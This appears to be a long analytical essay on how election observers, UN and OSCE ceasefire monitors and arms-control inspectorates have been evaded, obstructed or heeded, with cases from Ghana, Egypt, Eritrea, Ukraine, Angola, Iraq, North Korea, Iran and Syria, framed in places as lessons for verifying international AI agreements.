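Nahomi Ichino and Matthias Schündeln designed a field experiment in Ghana in 2008, when the country was updating its voter roll before an election. Parties can pad a roll by registering people who are too young, live elsewhere or have already registered. The researchers randomly chose 13 of 39 constituencies to receive Ghanaian observers, then randomly chose which registration areas within those 13 the observers would visit.

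The voter roll grew less in the constituencies with observers than in those without, so the observers deterred some of the padding. Within the constituencies with observers, the roll grew about a sixth less in the areas they visited than in the areas they did not. This comparison overstates what the observers prevented, because some of the missing registrations seemed to have moved to nearby areas.

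Joseph Asunka and four colleagues studied about 2,000 polling stations in 60 constituencies during Ghana's 2012 general election. They varied the share of stations with observers across constituencies, since it should be harder to shift misconduct to unobserved stations when most stations have observers. Fraud and violence both fell at the stations with observers.

In areas that one party dominated, the party workers moved fraud to stations without observers. In closely contested areas, they moved violence instead. The researchers attribute the difference to organisation, because relocating fraud takes a dense local network, including cooperative officials at the new station, whereas threatening voters takes much less. Displacement is therefore easiest for a party that already controls the area around the observer. A government that moved a banned training run from a declared data centre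 to a hidden one would be doing the same thing, and it would control the whole territory.

Cheating can also move to a different time or method. Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno found in 2012 that high-quality election monitoring was followed by declines in the rule of law, administrative performance and media freedom. They argue that leaders who expect observers on election day rig the contest earlier, by pressuring courts and journalists. Because they compared countries rather than randomly chosen polling stations, their evidence is weaker than the evidence from Ghana, but it covers manipulation that no polling-station experiment could detect.

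### When governments expect to be caught

The polling-station experiments are the best evidence that unarmed observers who can only watch and report change how people behave in front of them. These observers mostly restrain party workers and local officials, who each take a personal risk for a small share of the benefit. A president who decides to steal an election has much more to gain, commands the officials who count the votes, and can choose the methods that observers are worst at detecting. Nobody has randomly assigned observers to whole countries, so the evidence about presidents comes from comparisons between countries and from individual cases.

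Hyde argues in *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (2011) that by 2000 refusing observers had become a sure sign of fraud, so governments that intended to cheat invited them and hoped to hide the cheating. Hyde's figures suggest that inviting observers can benefit even governments that get caught. On the Polity index, a widely used measure of democracy that runs from −10 to 10, inviting observers is associated with a rise of 1.7 points and a negative report with a fall of 0.87. A government that invites observers and receives a negative report would still gain about 0.8 points compared with one that holds an election without them. Some of this gain probably arises because governments that are already reforming are more likely to invite observers.

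Observers do not always report what they should. Judith Kelley, who has studied election-observation missions across several decades, found that their verdicts depend partly on the interests of the governments that belong to the observer organisation or pay for it. She also found that observers were more lenient after a violent campaign, apparently because they feared setting off more violence. An undeserved favourable verdict does harm by making a fraudulent winner look legitimate.

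Observers may also approve a flawed election because they were watching a different part of the process. International missions largely praised the voting in Kenya's presidential election in August 2017. About three weeks later, the Supreme Court annulled the result because the electoral commission had broken the law in transmitting results from polling stations.

Outside observers correctly identified problems in Peru's 2000 election, and their reports discredited President Alberto Fujimori but did not stop him from cheating in the second round. Fujimori had invited several missions to dispel doubts about his rule. After the first round, the head of the Organization of American States mission said that "something sinister is happening here", and the main missions withdrew before the second round. According to Hyde, early official tallies then showed 1.4 million more votes than registered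 voters. Fujimori resigned later, after videotapes showed that his office had been bribing officials.

Governments caught cheating in elections can lose foreign aid. Hyde describes how donors suspended most aid to Haiti in the late 1990s and made its return conditional on fair elections. Observers judged the 2000 elections fundamentally flawed, and donors again suspended the aid or sent it through private organisations. But donors are generally reluctant to cut off the poorest countries and their own strategic allies, and leaders can see that. Hyde also expects leaders who get caught to be unusual, either because they have little to lose or because they lack the skill and support to hide their cheating. The number of condemned elections is therefore a poor measure of how often governments cheat or how often observers deter them.

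In Togo, the threat worked very slowly, because the government knew for 14 years what it was losing but for most of that time preferred to keep power. Donors suspended nearly all non-humanitarian aid in 1993 because President Gnassingbé Eyadéma would not allow a peaceful transition to democracy. He called an election that year and invited observers, but most suspended their missions before polling day because of the bad conditions. The delegation that stayed, from La Francophonie, an organisation of French-speaking countries that rarely criticises fraud, found nearly a third of the polling stations closed or nonexistent. Much the same happened in 1998 and 2003, and again in 2005 after Eyadéma's death. Togo held its first credible election in October 2007, and the European Union and other donors then resumed full cooperation.

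## Case studies of consent, spoilers and withdrawn missions

Election observers leave after a few weeks, but a mission on a ceasefire line may stay for decades, during which its host's reasons for accepting it may disappear. Histories of individual missions show how a government can make monitors useless while they are still there, and why some governments never try to do so.

### The UN force that left Egypt in 1967

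The UN General Assembly created the United Nations Emergency Force (UNEF) in November 1956, after Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt in the Suez crisis. Its mandate was to supervise the ceasefire and the invading armies' withdrawal, then act as a buffer between Egypt and Israel. According to the UN's history of the force, soldiers around the Gaza Strip watched 59 kilometres of armistice line from 72 posts by day and walked it in patrols of five to seven at night. They covered the desert frontier further south from eight outposts, with vehicles and aircraft. They could detain people who approached the line suspiciously, but fire only in self-defence.

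Raids across this line had been frequent before 1956. For the next ten years there were few incidents, most of them minor, while fighting continued on Israel's borders with Syria and Jordan. The contrast suggests that the force helped, but Egypt's own policy may explain much of the quiet. Egypt had told the people of Gaza to stay away from the line and ordered the police there to pursue offenders.

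Israel refused to have the force on its side of the line, so the force depended entirely on Egypt's consent. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1967), by U Thant, gives an almost hour-by-hour account of how that consent ended. On the evening of 16 May, an Egyptian brigadier handed the force's commander, Major-General Rikhye, a letter asking him to remove his troops from the border, and demanded that he give up two positions that same night. Rikhye answered that only the Secretary-General could order a withdrawal.

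On 17 May Egyptian troops occupied a UN observation post at El Sabha. The next day they turned sentries out of several others and gave one platoon fifteen minutes to leave its camp. The sentries did not resist, because they had no mandate to use force. Egypt's formal request for the UN force to leave reached U Thant at noon on 18 May, and he agreed that evening.

Many people blamed U Thant for agreeing so quickly to withdraw the force. He replied, in a United Nations report to the Security Council, that the buffer had ceased to exist when Egyptian troops moved up to the line, before he had received any request. He had also asked Israel to take the force on its side of the line, but Israel's ambassador called the idea entirely unacceptable. India and Yugoslavia, which supplied nearly half of the force's 3,378 personnel, had decided to bring their soldiers home whatever he did. The committee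 that advised him on the force could have called the General Assembly into session but chose not to, according to the United Nations' *Report by the Secretary-General*.

Egypt had promised in 1956 to exercise its rights over the force "in good faith", and the UN had promised to keep it there until its task was complete. U Thant reminded Egypt of this agreement on 17 May, without effect. He also told Egypt that UN observers had seen no troop movements on any of the ceasefire lines that should cause undue concern. Egypt had mobilised after Soviet warnings that Israel was massing troops against Syria, and the observers' accurate reports contradicted those warnings. Either President Nasser did not believe the observers, or he had other reasons to continue. Rival Arab governments had been taunting him for hiding behind the UN.

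Egypt then closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships, and Israel attacked on 5 June. Most of the peacekeepers were still waiting to go home, and 15 of them died in the fighting. The removal of the force gave Israel 18 days' warning, but Israel used the time to prepare its own attack, so the warning did not keep the peace. Nobody can know whether Egypt would have backed down if U Thant had refused to withdraw the force. But Egypt, as the host, could end the mission's work by occupying its posts, without anyone's permission.

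### A monitoring force that neither side can expel alone

Egypt and Israel fixed this weakness in their 1979 peace treaty, which bars either country from unilaterally demanding that the monitors leave. They had expected the UN to supply the monitors, but the Soviet Union opposed this in the Security Council, so Egypt, Israel and the United States created their own organisation, the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), in 1981. It began work in April 1982, when Israel finished withdrawing from the Sinai. It had about 2,500 troops in its early years and now has roughly half as many.

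The MFO checks limits on troops and weapons in four zones. Egypt may keep up to 22,000 soldiers in the zone nearest the Suez Canal, but only civilian police near the Israeli border. Israel must limit its forces in a narrow strip on its own side. American civilian observers inspect the zones by land and air at least twice a month, and within 48 hours if either side asks. They report their findings to both governments and normally do not publish them.

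Most violations the monitors have found have been small, such as a few extra vehicles in a restricted zone, and liaison officers could settle them quietly. The parties have also changed the limits when they needed to. After an insurgency grew in the Sinai from 2011, Israel allowed Egypt to bring in far more troops than the treaty permits. Early in 2025 Israeli officials complained that Egypt had exceeded even the agreed increases, but the dispute did not threaten the treaty.

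The United States gives the arrangement much of its force. In 1979 it promised Israel that it would consider diplomatic, economic and military measures if Egypt violated the treaty. American soldiers serve in the MFO, and Egypt has received about 1.3 billion dollars a year in American military aid since the 1980s. Egypt could lose that aid if it seriously violated the treaty, a much larger penalty than bad publicity. Mohamed Morsi became president of Egypt in 2012. His movement, the Muslim Brotherhood, had long opposed the treaty, but he kept to it. The aid is a plausible reason, though Egypt would have had strong reasons to avoid war with Israel even without it.

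It is hard to say how much the monitors contribute. Egypt recovered the Sinai under the treaty and so lost its main reason to fight. The peninsula also puts about 200 kilometres of thinly populated desert between the Suez Canal and the Israeli border, and Israel can watch it with its own aircraft and satellites. The MFO's record therefore shows that monitors can work for more than forty years when both parties want the agreement and a powerful state rewards them for keeping it, but not that monitors would restrain a government that wanted to attack.

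### Ethiopia, Eritrea and a mission without fuel

Ethiopia and Eritrea fought a border war from 1998 to 2000 that killed tens of thousands of people. Their ceasefire created a buffer zone 25 kilometres deep inside Eritrea. The UN Mission in Ethiopia and Eritrea (UNMEE) had up to 4,200 military personnel, including 220 observers, to check that Eritrean troops stayed out of the zone and that Ethiopian troops stayed behind it. An independent commission was to decide where the border ran, and both governments promised to accept its ruling.

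In April 2002 the commission ruled that Badme, the town where the war had started, was in Eritrea. Ethiopia refused to hand it over. The peacekeepers had no authority to enforce the ruling, and the Security Council urged Ethiopia to comply but did not punish it. Ethiopia was an important partner of the United States against Islamist groups in the region, and Eritrea had few allies.

Eritrea could not make Ethiopia leave Badme, so it obstructed the UN mission. In October 2005 it banned the mission's helicopters, and then restricted its patrols at night. Without helicopters to evacuate the wounded, the mission abandoned nearly half of its posts, and the UN estimated that the mission could watch less than half of the zone. In December Eritrea ordered North American and European staff to leave. The Security Council demanded that Eritrea lift the restrictions and threatened further measures, but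 it imposed none and cut the mission's authorised size to 2,300 in 2006 and 1,700 in 2007.

The monitors could still see large violations. In October 2006 they reported that about 1,500 Eritrean soldiers had entered the zone with tanks. The UN called this a major breach of the ceasefire, but the soldiers stayed. In December 2007 Eritrea cut off the mission's fuel supply. The peacekeepers tried to move into Ethiopia, but Eritrean troops stopped many of them. The Security Council closed the mission at the end of July 2008.

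Eritrea was the more obvious spoiler because it obstructed the UN, but Ethiopia had already broken the central promise of the peace agreement without interfering with the monitors. The UN was monitoring troop positions, while the dispute was about a ruling that nobody would enforce. Eritrea lost its reason to cooperate once it was clear that cooperating would not bring Badme back.

The two armies did not return to full-scale war after the mission left, although they fought a serious battle in 2016 before their leaders declared peace in 2018. By 2008, the exhaustion of both countries may therefore have mattered more to the ceasefire than the monitors did. The monitors may still have had their greatest effect in the first years, when the armies were separating.

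### Counting violations in eastern Ukraine

The OSCE sent unarmed monitors to Ukraine in March 2014, shortly after Russia seized Crimea. The Minsk agreements of September 2014 and February 2015 were meant to end the fighting between the Ukrainian army and Russian-backed forces in the east, and the monitors' main task became checking the ceasefire and the withdrawal of heavy weapons. The mission eventually had about 700 monitors, who used patrols, cameras and drones.

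The mission recorded more than 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017, or about 1,100 a day, and still recorded about 94,000 in 2021. It counted individual explosions and bursts of fire, so one exchange of artillery could add hundreds to the total. The totals are therefore a reasonable guide to the amount of shooting, but not to how often commanders decided to break the ceasefire.

The mission had no mandate to say who was responsible for violations, as *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, points out. Its reports described the direction and distance of the firing, and readers could often work out who had fired. But Russia maintained that it was not a party to the war, and the mission could not formally contradict it without naming violators. In August 2018, for example, a drone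 filmed trucks driving into Ukraine from Russia at night on a dirt track, where there was no official crossing. The mission published what it had seen, Russia denied sending anything, and no action followed.

Charap and colleagues also blame the agreements. The Minsk agreements had no procedure for settling disputes about incidents and no sanctions for violations. They also left out the coordinates of the security zone, so the two sides could disagree, in good or bad faith, about where their weapons were allowed to be. When deadlines passed, the parties continued the process only as a formality because the agreements had no provision for revision.

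There were some consequences outside the agreements. In 2015 the European Union tied its economic sanctions on Russia to full implementation of Minsk, and it renewed them every six months. But the sanctions did not depend on the monitors' counts, so Russia got no relief for a quieter week on the front. The clearest improvement came in July 2020, when the parties agreed on stricter rules for their own troops and the shooting fell sharply. The monitors were already there, so the difference was the soldiers' new orders.

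The OSCE's monitors in Ukraine recorded a surge in firing in mid-February 2022, and Russia invaded on the 24th. Russia had assembled most of the invasion force on Russian and Belarusian territory, where the mission had no right to go, but the United States had already made the buildup public using satellite pictures and intelligence. The buildup was therefore almost fully detected, but detection did not deter the attack. The invasion made the mission irrelevant, and Russia then ended it by blocking the renewal of its mandate, which it could do because the OSCE decides by consensus. The mandate ran out on 31 March.

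### How a host obstructs monitors without expelling them

Expelling a mission attracts attention and looks like an admission, so a government with something to hide can usually do better by bargaining for a smaller or narrower mission before it arrives. Angola's government accepted a UN mission in 1991 only reluctantly, seeing it as an infringement of its sovereignty, and the mission it got was small. Russia let the OSCE watch only two of its border crossings with the separatist areas of Ukraine, and in 2021 it refused to renew even that limited arrangement.

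Once monitors have arrived, the host can interfere with where they go and what they see. Eritrea banned the UN mission's helicopter flights and night patrols, expelled staff of certain nationalities, and then cut off its fuel. In eastern Ukraine, armed men turned OSCE patrols back at checkpoints, and the mission's drones were regularly jammed or shot at. The reasons given were often plausible, such as mines on the road, and they could be true, since a mine killed an American paramedic on an OSCE patrol in 2017.

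A host may also admit monitors but control what they can do. In Cambodia in 1992, the Khmer Rouge, whose rule in the 1970s had killed nearly two million people, let a few UN observers into its territory. It restricted them so tightly that they resembled hostages, according to an account quoted in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman, 2000). In Rwanda in early 1994, the UN commander, General Roméo Dallaire, wanted to search for hidden weapons. UN headquarters told him to do so only with the local authorities, some of whom his informant had implicated in the plot he was investigating.

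The parties to a joint commission, in which officers from both sides examine incidents together, can obstruct it from the inside. Cedric de Coning, a Norwegian researcher on peace operations, writes in The Global Observatory's *What Would It Take for a Ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine* that the parties often withhold or manipulate information and fight over every issue.

Partial obstruction does more damage than it seems to. If monitors can patrol only 40% of a zone, the host can move its troops through the other 60%, and the mission will report that the zone is quiet. If refusing inspection is a sign of bad intentions, as Fortna argues, each small restriction should be a sign too, but a single cancelled flight seldom seems serious enough to risk a crisis over.

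### Spoilers in Angola and Mozambique

The political scientist Stephen Stedman studied how third parties deal with spoilers, the groups that try to undermine civil war settlements. Some spoilers are outside the agreement and attack it openly. Others sign it and cheat, and these are harder for monitors to deal with. Spoilers who sign have to comply enough to seem sincere while keeping the ability to fight.

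Stedman sorts spoilers by what they want and argues that each type calls for a different response. Inducement means giving a spoiler some of what it asks for. Socialisation means setting standards of acceptable behaviour, then using rewards, penalties and persuasion to hold the spoiler to them. Coercion means threatening or punishing it, or reducing its ability to do harm.

| Type of spoiler | What it wants | Response that Stedman recommends | Example |
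|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Specific things, such as recognition or safety | Inducement, if the other parties can accept the demands | RENAMO in Mozambique |
| Greedy | More when cheating is cheap, less when it is costly | Long-term socialisation, with coercion where necessary | UNITA in Angola |
| Total | All the power, whatever the cost | Force, or carrying on without the spoiler and protecting the others | The Khmer Rouge in Cambodia |

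Angola's government and the rebel movement UNITA signed a peace agreement at Bicesse, Portugal, in May 1991. They were to gather their troops in camps, send many of them home, merge the rest into one army and hold elections within 18 months. The parties were responsible for doing this themselves. The UN sent about 350 military observers, with some police and election staff, to a country more than twice the size of France.

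The observers could see that the plan was failing. By May 1992, about 70% of an estimated 160,000 soldiers had registered at the camps, but only 6,000 had gone home. UN monitors counted at least 16 clashes that could have grown into major fighting. UNITA was hiding weapons and moving soldiers into new areas. A senior aide to UNITA leader Jonas Savimbi defected and told the United States about a plan to seize Angola quickly, but American officials were more worried that the government would refuse to accept an electoral defeat.

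The elections went ahead in September 1992 with both armies intact. International observers found the vote free of intimidation and fraud. President José Eduardo dos Santos received about 49.5% of the vote to Savimbi's 40%, just short of the majority he needed to avoid a second round. Savimbi claimed fraud and went back to war.

South Africa's foreign minister proposed shelving the election and forming a joint government, and the United States began pressing the government to share power. In Stedman's view, this inducement convinced Savimbi that other countries would tolerate the war. American diplomats in Angola had recommended an ultimatum, but the United States had backed Savimbi for years and he had influential friends in Washington. About 300,000 people had died by the time he returned to negotiations in November 1993, after the government's army had recovered lost ground and the UN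 had imposed sanctions.

Mozambique's government and RENAMO, a rebel movement that South Africa had trained and supplied, signed their peace agreement in October 1992, just as Angola's was collapsing. RENAMO was notorious for killing civilians and abducting children to use as soldiers, and many observers expected its leader, Afonso Dhlakama, to behave like Savimbi. The UN sent more than 6,000 troops and spent about 800 million dollars.

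RENAMO boycotted the process for three months and kept finding new grievances. Aldo Ajello, the UN's representative, had an Italian fund of 15 million dollars to help RENAMO become a political party, and he could release the money as RENAMO complied. Leaders of neighbouring countries received Dhlakama, RENAMO's leader, as a national politician, which he badly wanted. In October 1993 the UN threatened to leave, and RENAMO cooperated for a while. The threat became less believable as the election approached, because the UN had spent too much to leave. When Dhlakama tried to boycott the vote in October 1994, Zimbabwe and South Africa warned him that they would not accept it. He gave in, lost the election and took his party into parliament.

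Stedman's explanation is that Dhlakama wanted recognition and Savimbi wanted to rule. It's a plausible reading of both men, but the two countries differed in several other ways that could account for the outcome:

- UNITA could pay for a war with diamonds, while RENAMO had no comparable income.
- Both armies in Mozambique had shrunk to several thousand men by the election, too few for a quick victory.
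- The UN had far more people and money in Mozambique.
- Mozambique's neighbours had watched Angola fall apart and had discussed what to do if Dhlakama rejected the result.

The two cases differ in at least five ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. The last difference also means the cases are not independent, because the success in Mozambique was partly a result of the failure in Angola. Stedman acknowledges this problem and calls his findings provisional. All five of his cases date from the 1990s and had the UN as the main overseer, and none included an attempt to defeat a spoiler by force.

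It is also hard to tell a spoiler's type before the outcome is known. Stedman says that he judged intentions from evidence available at the time. Yet people who knew Mozambique well disputed that RENAMO's aims were limited, and if Dhlakama had gone back to war in 1994, the same boycotts and demands would have looked like the behaviour of a greedy spoiler. RENAMO took up arms again in 2013, on a much smaller scale, and signed another peace agreement in 2019. The types are useful for thinking about what a government might want, but a mission that must choose its response in advance may have little idea which type it is facing.

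Rwanda shows how dangerous it can be to misjudge who wants a mission to stay. In January 1994 Dallaire warned the UN that extremists were training militias to exterminate the Tutsi minority and planned to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that the UN would leave. In early April the Security Council threatened to end the mission if the parties did not carry out their peace agreement. President Juvénal Habyarimana, who had been stalling, gave way on 6 April, and assassins killed him that night. The threat had worked on Habyarimana because he wanted the UN to stay, but the extremists wanted it to leave. They killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, the UN reduced its force, and the genocide killed more than 800,000 people.

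### Whether a mission can give cover to the violator

Critics argue that a powerless mission is worse than none. A government preparing for war can point to its cooperation with the monitors, and other governments can use the mission as proof that they are doing something. UNITA, for example, used the calm of the Bicesse agreement to move soldiers and hide weapons. Stedman adds that UN officials tend to assume that anyone who signs an agreement means to keep it, and so play down violations. They may also avoid blaming one side for fear of seeming partial. Ukrainians made a similar complaint about the OSCE, which listed violations on both sides of the line in its reports without saying who had started the shooting.

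A record is useful even if nobody enforces the agreement. Without the OSCE's monitors, there would have been only the two armies' accounts of each other. The European Court of Human Rights used the OSCE's reports among its evidence in considering whether Russia had controlled the separatist areas since 2014. The monitors also arranged local pauses in the shooting so that engineers could repair water pipes and power lines, which helped people on both sides whatever Moscow intended.

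Both arguments have some force, but a record that courts use years later is a weak deterrent, because a leader planning an invasion expects to win and seldom expects to face a judge. The criticism applies best to missions that are not allowed to say who broke the agreement, since their silence gives the violator the benefit of the doubt. A mandate to name violators would remove much of this protection, but it would also make violators more likely to obstruct the monitors or refuse to accept them. Negotiators may therefore have to choose between a mission that can name violators and one that both sides will host.

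### Monitoring a new ceasefire in Ukraine

Recent proposals for Ukraine mostly try to fix what went wrong with the earlier mission. Charap and colleagues recommend a formal, precise agreement, a demilitarised zone, a joint commission and a large third-party monitoring mission, along with procedures for deciding who broke the ceasefire and punishing them. They would treat interference with drones and sensors as a violation in itself. They also propose that repeated violations automatically reopen the parts of the agreement that are not working.

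The line between Russian and Ukrainian forces is far too long for people alone to monitor, running for more than 3,300 kilometres, including northern border areas and stretches of water. At the ratio of past peacekeeping missions, about 100 soldiers per kilometre, it would need roughly 330,000 peacekeepers, several times as many as the UN has worldwide. The RAND proposal would use drones, cameras, tethered balloons, radar and satellites to cover most of it. Russia and Ukraine already have such equipment, so the mission would rarely tell them anything new, but the monitors would have their own evidence and would not have to rely on either army's word.

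De Coning is more sceptical of monitoring done mostly from a distance. He points out in The Global Observatory that cloud and bad weather block the view of satellites and drones, and that the many incidents along the old front line needed someone to follow them up every day. He also insists on separating neutral monitors from troops who guarantee one side's security. European soldiers in Ukraine would be there to defend the country, so Russia could not be expected to trust their reports.

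The Sinai seems to be a counterexample to his view, since the United States is both a guarantor there and a leading member of the monitoring force. But the United States supports both Egypt and Israel, and both would lose a great deal by offending it. No country has that relationship with both Russia and Ukraine. De Coning considers the UN the most suitable monitor, partly because Russia has a veto in the Security Council, as do Ukraine's allies Britain and France, so all three could be confident that the UN would protect their interests.

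Events in 2026 have made that confidence harder to establish. In June a senior Ukrainian official said that Ukraine might revise its offer of a ceasefire along the front line if the Security Council did not call for a full and unconditional end to the fighting (The Straits Times, *Ukraine may recalibrate its offer of ceasefire with Russia, envoy tells UN*, 2026). In October the UN appointed a Russian diplomat to oversee its work on clearing mines, and a Ukrainian spokesman replied that "Moscow has mined the United Nations" (Myronyshena, *UN appoints Russian diplomat to oversee mine action*, 2026). Ukraine would also have to trust the UN to choose impartial ceasefire monitors, though this appointment is unrelated to ceasefire monitoring.

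The two armies did manage a small truce that month. Melania Trump, the wife of the American president, helped broker a pause around Oleshky, a Russian-occupied town where 1,700 to 2,000 people remained (Pedler, 2026, *Ukraine vows to honor Melania Trump ceasefire as it comes into force*). Russian and Ukrainian representatives coordinated aid deliveries and civilian evacuations between themselves. Ukrainian officials hope the truce can be a model for wider de-escalation (Raufoglu, *Ukraine Hopes Oleshky Can Serve As Model For Wider Truce*). It may help build working contacts, but it covered one town for a short time, and neither army had much to gain by breaking it. Both would have much more to gain by breaking a truce along the whole front.

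### Missions with less money and a divided Security Council

Any new UN mission would start from a weak position. In October 2025 the UN announced that it would cut about a quarter of the troops and police in nine missions because of a funding shortfall, mostly in US contributions. In 2023 Mali's military government demanded that the UN leave, and more than 10,000 peacekeepers left within about six months. In August 2025 the Security Council, under American pressure, decided that the mission in southern Lebanon, which began in 1978, would end at the close of 2026.

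These decisions matter to a government deciding whether to cheat. If it expects the monitors to lose their funding in two years, it can wait. If it has a friend among the five permanent members of the Council, it can expect a veto on any serious punishment. Ethiopia escaped punishment without a veto because no powerful government wanted to punish it.

Some specialists think observers are the part of peacekeeping most worth saving because they are cheap. In *The Future of United Nations Peace Operations*, edited by Koops and Dal Dosso (2025), Annika Hilding Norberg and four co-authors, several of them former UN commanders, note that observing and reporting on military activity was the most common task in UN mandates from 1948 to 2023. They propose a standing group of trained observers who could reach a new mission within 10 days and hand over to others within 90 days. The group would draw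 on the UN's oldest mission, in the Middle East, which has helped start 14 others.

A faster start would help in the first weeks of a ceasefire, when accidents and rumours are likely to be common. It would not give the observers access to places the host wanted to hide, or make anyone act on their reports. The UN has occasionally had a mission that the host could not dismiss. *Blue Sensors* (Dorn, 2004) gives the example of the observers on the Iraq-Kuwait border after the 1991 Gulf War, whom only the Security Council could withdraw. The Council could impose this on Iraq because Iraq had just lost a war and the permanent members agreed. Russia would veto a similar resolution against itself.

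## The record of arms control inspectorates

Peacekeepers usually watch places where armies have recently fought, and much of what they look for is visible from a road or a helicopter. Arms inspectors look for secret laboratories, uranium plants and stockpiles, often in countries that have been at peace for decades. The inspectors' record is therefore better evidence about hidden technical violations, although it contains only a handful of known cases.

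### Four ways of checking

Most inspections take place at sites a state has declared, where inspectors check a sample of the material against the operator's records. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers and the state has emptied ten. If inspectors open n containers at random, the probability that they miss all ten is about (1 − n/1,000)^10, so they have to open about 260 for a 95% chance of finding an empty one.

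If a state takes a little material from each of 100 containers, opening 30 is enough, but the measurements must be precise enough to show a small loss. Inspectors therefore make quick, rough measurements of many containers and precise measurements of a smaller sample (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a diversion.

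Inspectors have no list to check at an undeclared site, so they need a reason to suspect the place and a right to enter it. The IAEA's standard agreement with states gives it little power to investigate such places. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement from the 1990s, lets inspectors visit many more locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples that can reveal traces of uranium. Baker finds that the IAEA still depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. IAEA analysts also compare each state's declarations with inspection results, trade data and published research, according to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026). Ruling out secret work takes a long time, and for 2021 the IAEA had not finished doing so for 60 of the 132 states that had both agreements in force.

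A member of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention that accuses another member of violating the treaty can request a challenge inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, can then inspect any location in the accused state at short notice.

Remote sensing needs no access to the site. Satellites photograph missile silos, and seismic stations record underground explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, but its network of about 300 monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Remote sensors are much less useful for finding a laboratory that grows anthrax, because the work produces no signal detectable from a distance.

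The table covers six cases in which a state broke a weapons treaty or faced serious accusations of doing so. "In time" means early enough for other governments to respond before the state had achieved what it wanted from the violation.

| Case | Detected? | In time? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's nuclear programme, before 1991 | Only after Iraq lost a war | Yes, because of the war | Inspectors dismantled it, under sanctions |
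| North Korea's plutonium, from 1992 | Yes, by the IAEA | Yes, 14 years before the first test | A temporary freeze, then sanctions |
| Iran's secret nuclear sites, from 2002 | Yes, after exiles exposed them | Yes | Sanctions, an agreement, later bombing |
| Syria's chemical weapons, from 2013 | The attacks were, but not the hidden stock | No | Suspended rights, some air strikes |
| Russia's alleged use of chemicals in Ukraine | Partly; inspectors have named no culprit | No | National sanctions, lost council seat |
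| Soviet biological weapons, from the 1970s | Yes, by defectors | No | Private diplomatic pressure |

### Nuclear inspectors in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq ran much of its secret nuclear programme in buildings next to the ones that IAEA inspectors visited. The inspectors had no right to enter the neighbouring buildings during routine inspections, and foreign intelligence agencies also missed how far the work had gone. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel that the inspectors were monitoring. Iraq lost the Gulf War before it could finish the bomb, and the victors sent inspectors to find the rest of the programme.

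Baker traces the gap to the assumptions of the negotiators of the standard agreement around 1970. They expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, thought most states could not build them, and believed that governments would refuse wider inspections. Iraq's near success changed governments' minds and led to the Additional Protocol.

The inspectors did well in North Korea. On their first visits in 1992, they found that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea then refused the IAEA's demand for access to two suspected waste sites. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of new reactors, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors,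 left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and tested its first bomb in 2006.

Other governments therefore had years of warning but no response they were willing to use and that North Korea feared enough. An American attack could have led North Korea to shell Seoul, which is within range of its artillery. The freeze suggests that inspection combined with rewards can restrain a determined government for a while, though North Korea appears to have moved some of its effort to a method the inspectors were not watching.

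According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although IAEA reports showed Iran complying. Iran then began to exceed the limits. Its government had learned that it could be punished even when it complied, which weakens deterrence much as a false alarm does in the inspection game.

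On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

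The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that were known to be operating, but it also ended most of the monitoring. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites or accounted for its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. In the latest quarter, the only inspections were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Western governments complain that the IAEA has lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of counts, seals and camera footage that lets inspectors say where material is. Even if inspectors return, they will have to reconstruct at least a year and a half of missing records.

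Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran has told the UN nuclear agency that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while Iran faces military threats. The threats are real. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that a second war began on 28 February 2026 and that attacks again hit nuclear sites. But Western governments say nothing technical prevents access, and a government hiding uranium would give the same reason for refusing as one that feared another attack.

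### Chemical inspectors in Syria and Russia

A sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people in August 2013. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that autumn, under threat of American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. According to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*, the programme seemed to be gone by 2016, but later investigations proved that Syria had continued to use chemical weapons. The threat of force produced a large, verified reduction in Syria's stockpile, but not full compliance.

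Investigators of chemical attacks in Syria had trouble getting permission to name the attackers. Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW at the time, set up a fact-finding mission that has examined more than 80 reported incidents and found that chemical weapons were used in more than 20. Üzümcü recalls in *The alleged use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2024) that the mission's mandate did not cover who was responsible. A joint UN-OPCW body that could assign blame attributed three attacks to Syrian forces and one to the Islamic State group, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. OPCW members then voted to create their own team, which by May 2024 had blamed Syrian forces for five attacks and Islamic State for one.

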